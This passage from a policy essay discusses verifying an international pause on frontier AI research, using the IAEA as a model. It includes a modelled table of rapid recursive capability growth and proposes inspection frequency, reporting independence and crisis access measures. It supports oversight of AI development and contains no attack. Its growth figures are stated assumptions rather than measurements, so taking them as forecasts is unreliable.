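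The margin also fails if AI speeds up AI research. Gan models that case, using a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 100, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The full journey takes 18 months. Solving Gan's equation for each quarter gives these readings:

| Month | Capability reading | Gain since the last reading |
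|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 18 | 8 |
| 12 | 29 | 12 |
| 15 | 49 | 20 |
| 18 | 100 | 51 |

If the red line is at 70, someone who read the month-15 report and expected another gain of 20 points would forecast 69 for the next quarter, just short of the line. The project would cross the line before the end of month 17 and reach the end of the scale at month 18, two weeks before the next report appeared. Monthly reports would help only a little, because readers would see the month-17 figure of 75 about two weeks before the project reached the end of the scale.

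These rates are assumptions. Gan sets research at the top of the scale to run ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute, and nobody can measure capability on such a scale. Mazarr expects a slower and more uneven transition, with AI becoming strong in different fields at different times. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Even so, a body that kept the IAEA's timetable would work only in the slower cases, not in the fast ones where governments would need it most.

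### Design choices

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that representatives of some signatory states could staff the verification body. Rivals might trust staff from their own countries, but the body would fail if either side could block a report. Its head should be able to publish the main figures without anyone's consent, as the IAEA's Director General does. Companies could keep the supporting evidence secret if the report described what they had withheld, as METR's report on Anthropic did. The public would need only totals by country. Documents sent to dozens of governments should omit the locations of particular training runs, because one of those governments would probably leak them.

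How often an inspectorate measures something should depend on how fast it changes. A quarterly count may be enough for chips, because factories produce them at a fairly predictable rate. Large training runs need advance notice. Belfield would have companies tell their governments before they begin one, and eventually submit a risk assessment or ask for approval. The inspectorate could receive the same notice and watch the run as it happened. Gan's model implies that the deadline for detecting a breach should shorten every few months, because a one-year deadline that works at the start of a pause would be too long a year later.

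The IAEA kept its inspectors' measurements separate from its Board's judgments, but Israel still quoted the Board's judgment to support claims the inspectors had not made. An AI body could require any verdict to reproduce the inspectors' current assessment in full, including findings that favour the accused, such as the one the June 2025 resolution left out. The body should also publish its own estimate of how much danger a given amount of compute implies, with its assumptions stated, or politicians and journalists will make their own.

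**Access during a crisis.** Inspectors will leave if bombs are falling, so the agreement has to prepare for their absence. Two AI powers could send encrypted copies of monitoring data to a third country, which would release them when inspections resumed or both sides agreed. In Iran in 2021, by contrast, the recordings stayed under seal on site. The two powers could also promise not to attack or sabotage any site under inspection. Mazarr's mutual pledge would cover this, although he doubts that promises alone would be enough. A refusal to admit inspectors should count less against a country when it follows an explicit threat to the site.

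The choice of penalty would also affect inspectors' access. If one country answered a breach by restarting its own research, inspectors could stay in both countries and report on the race that followed. If it struck the data centre instead, they would probably have to leave.
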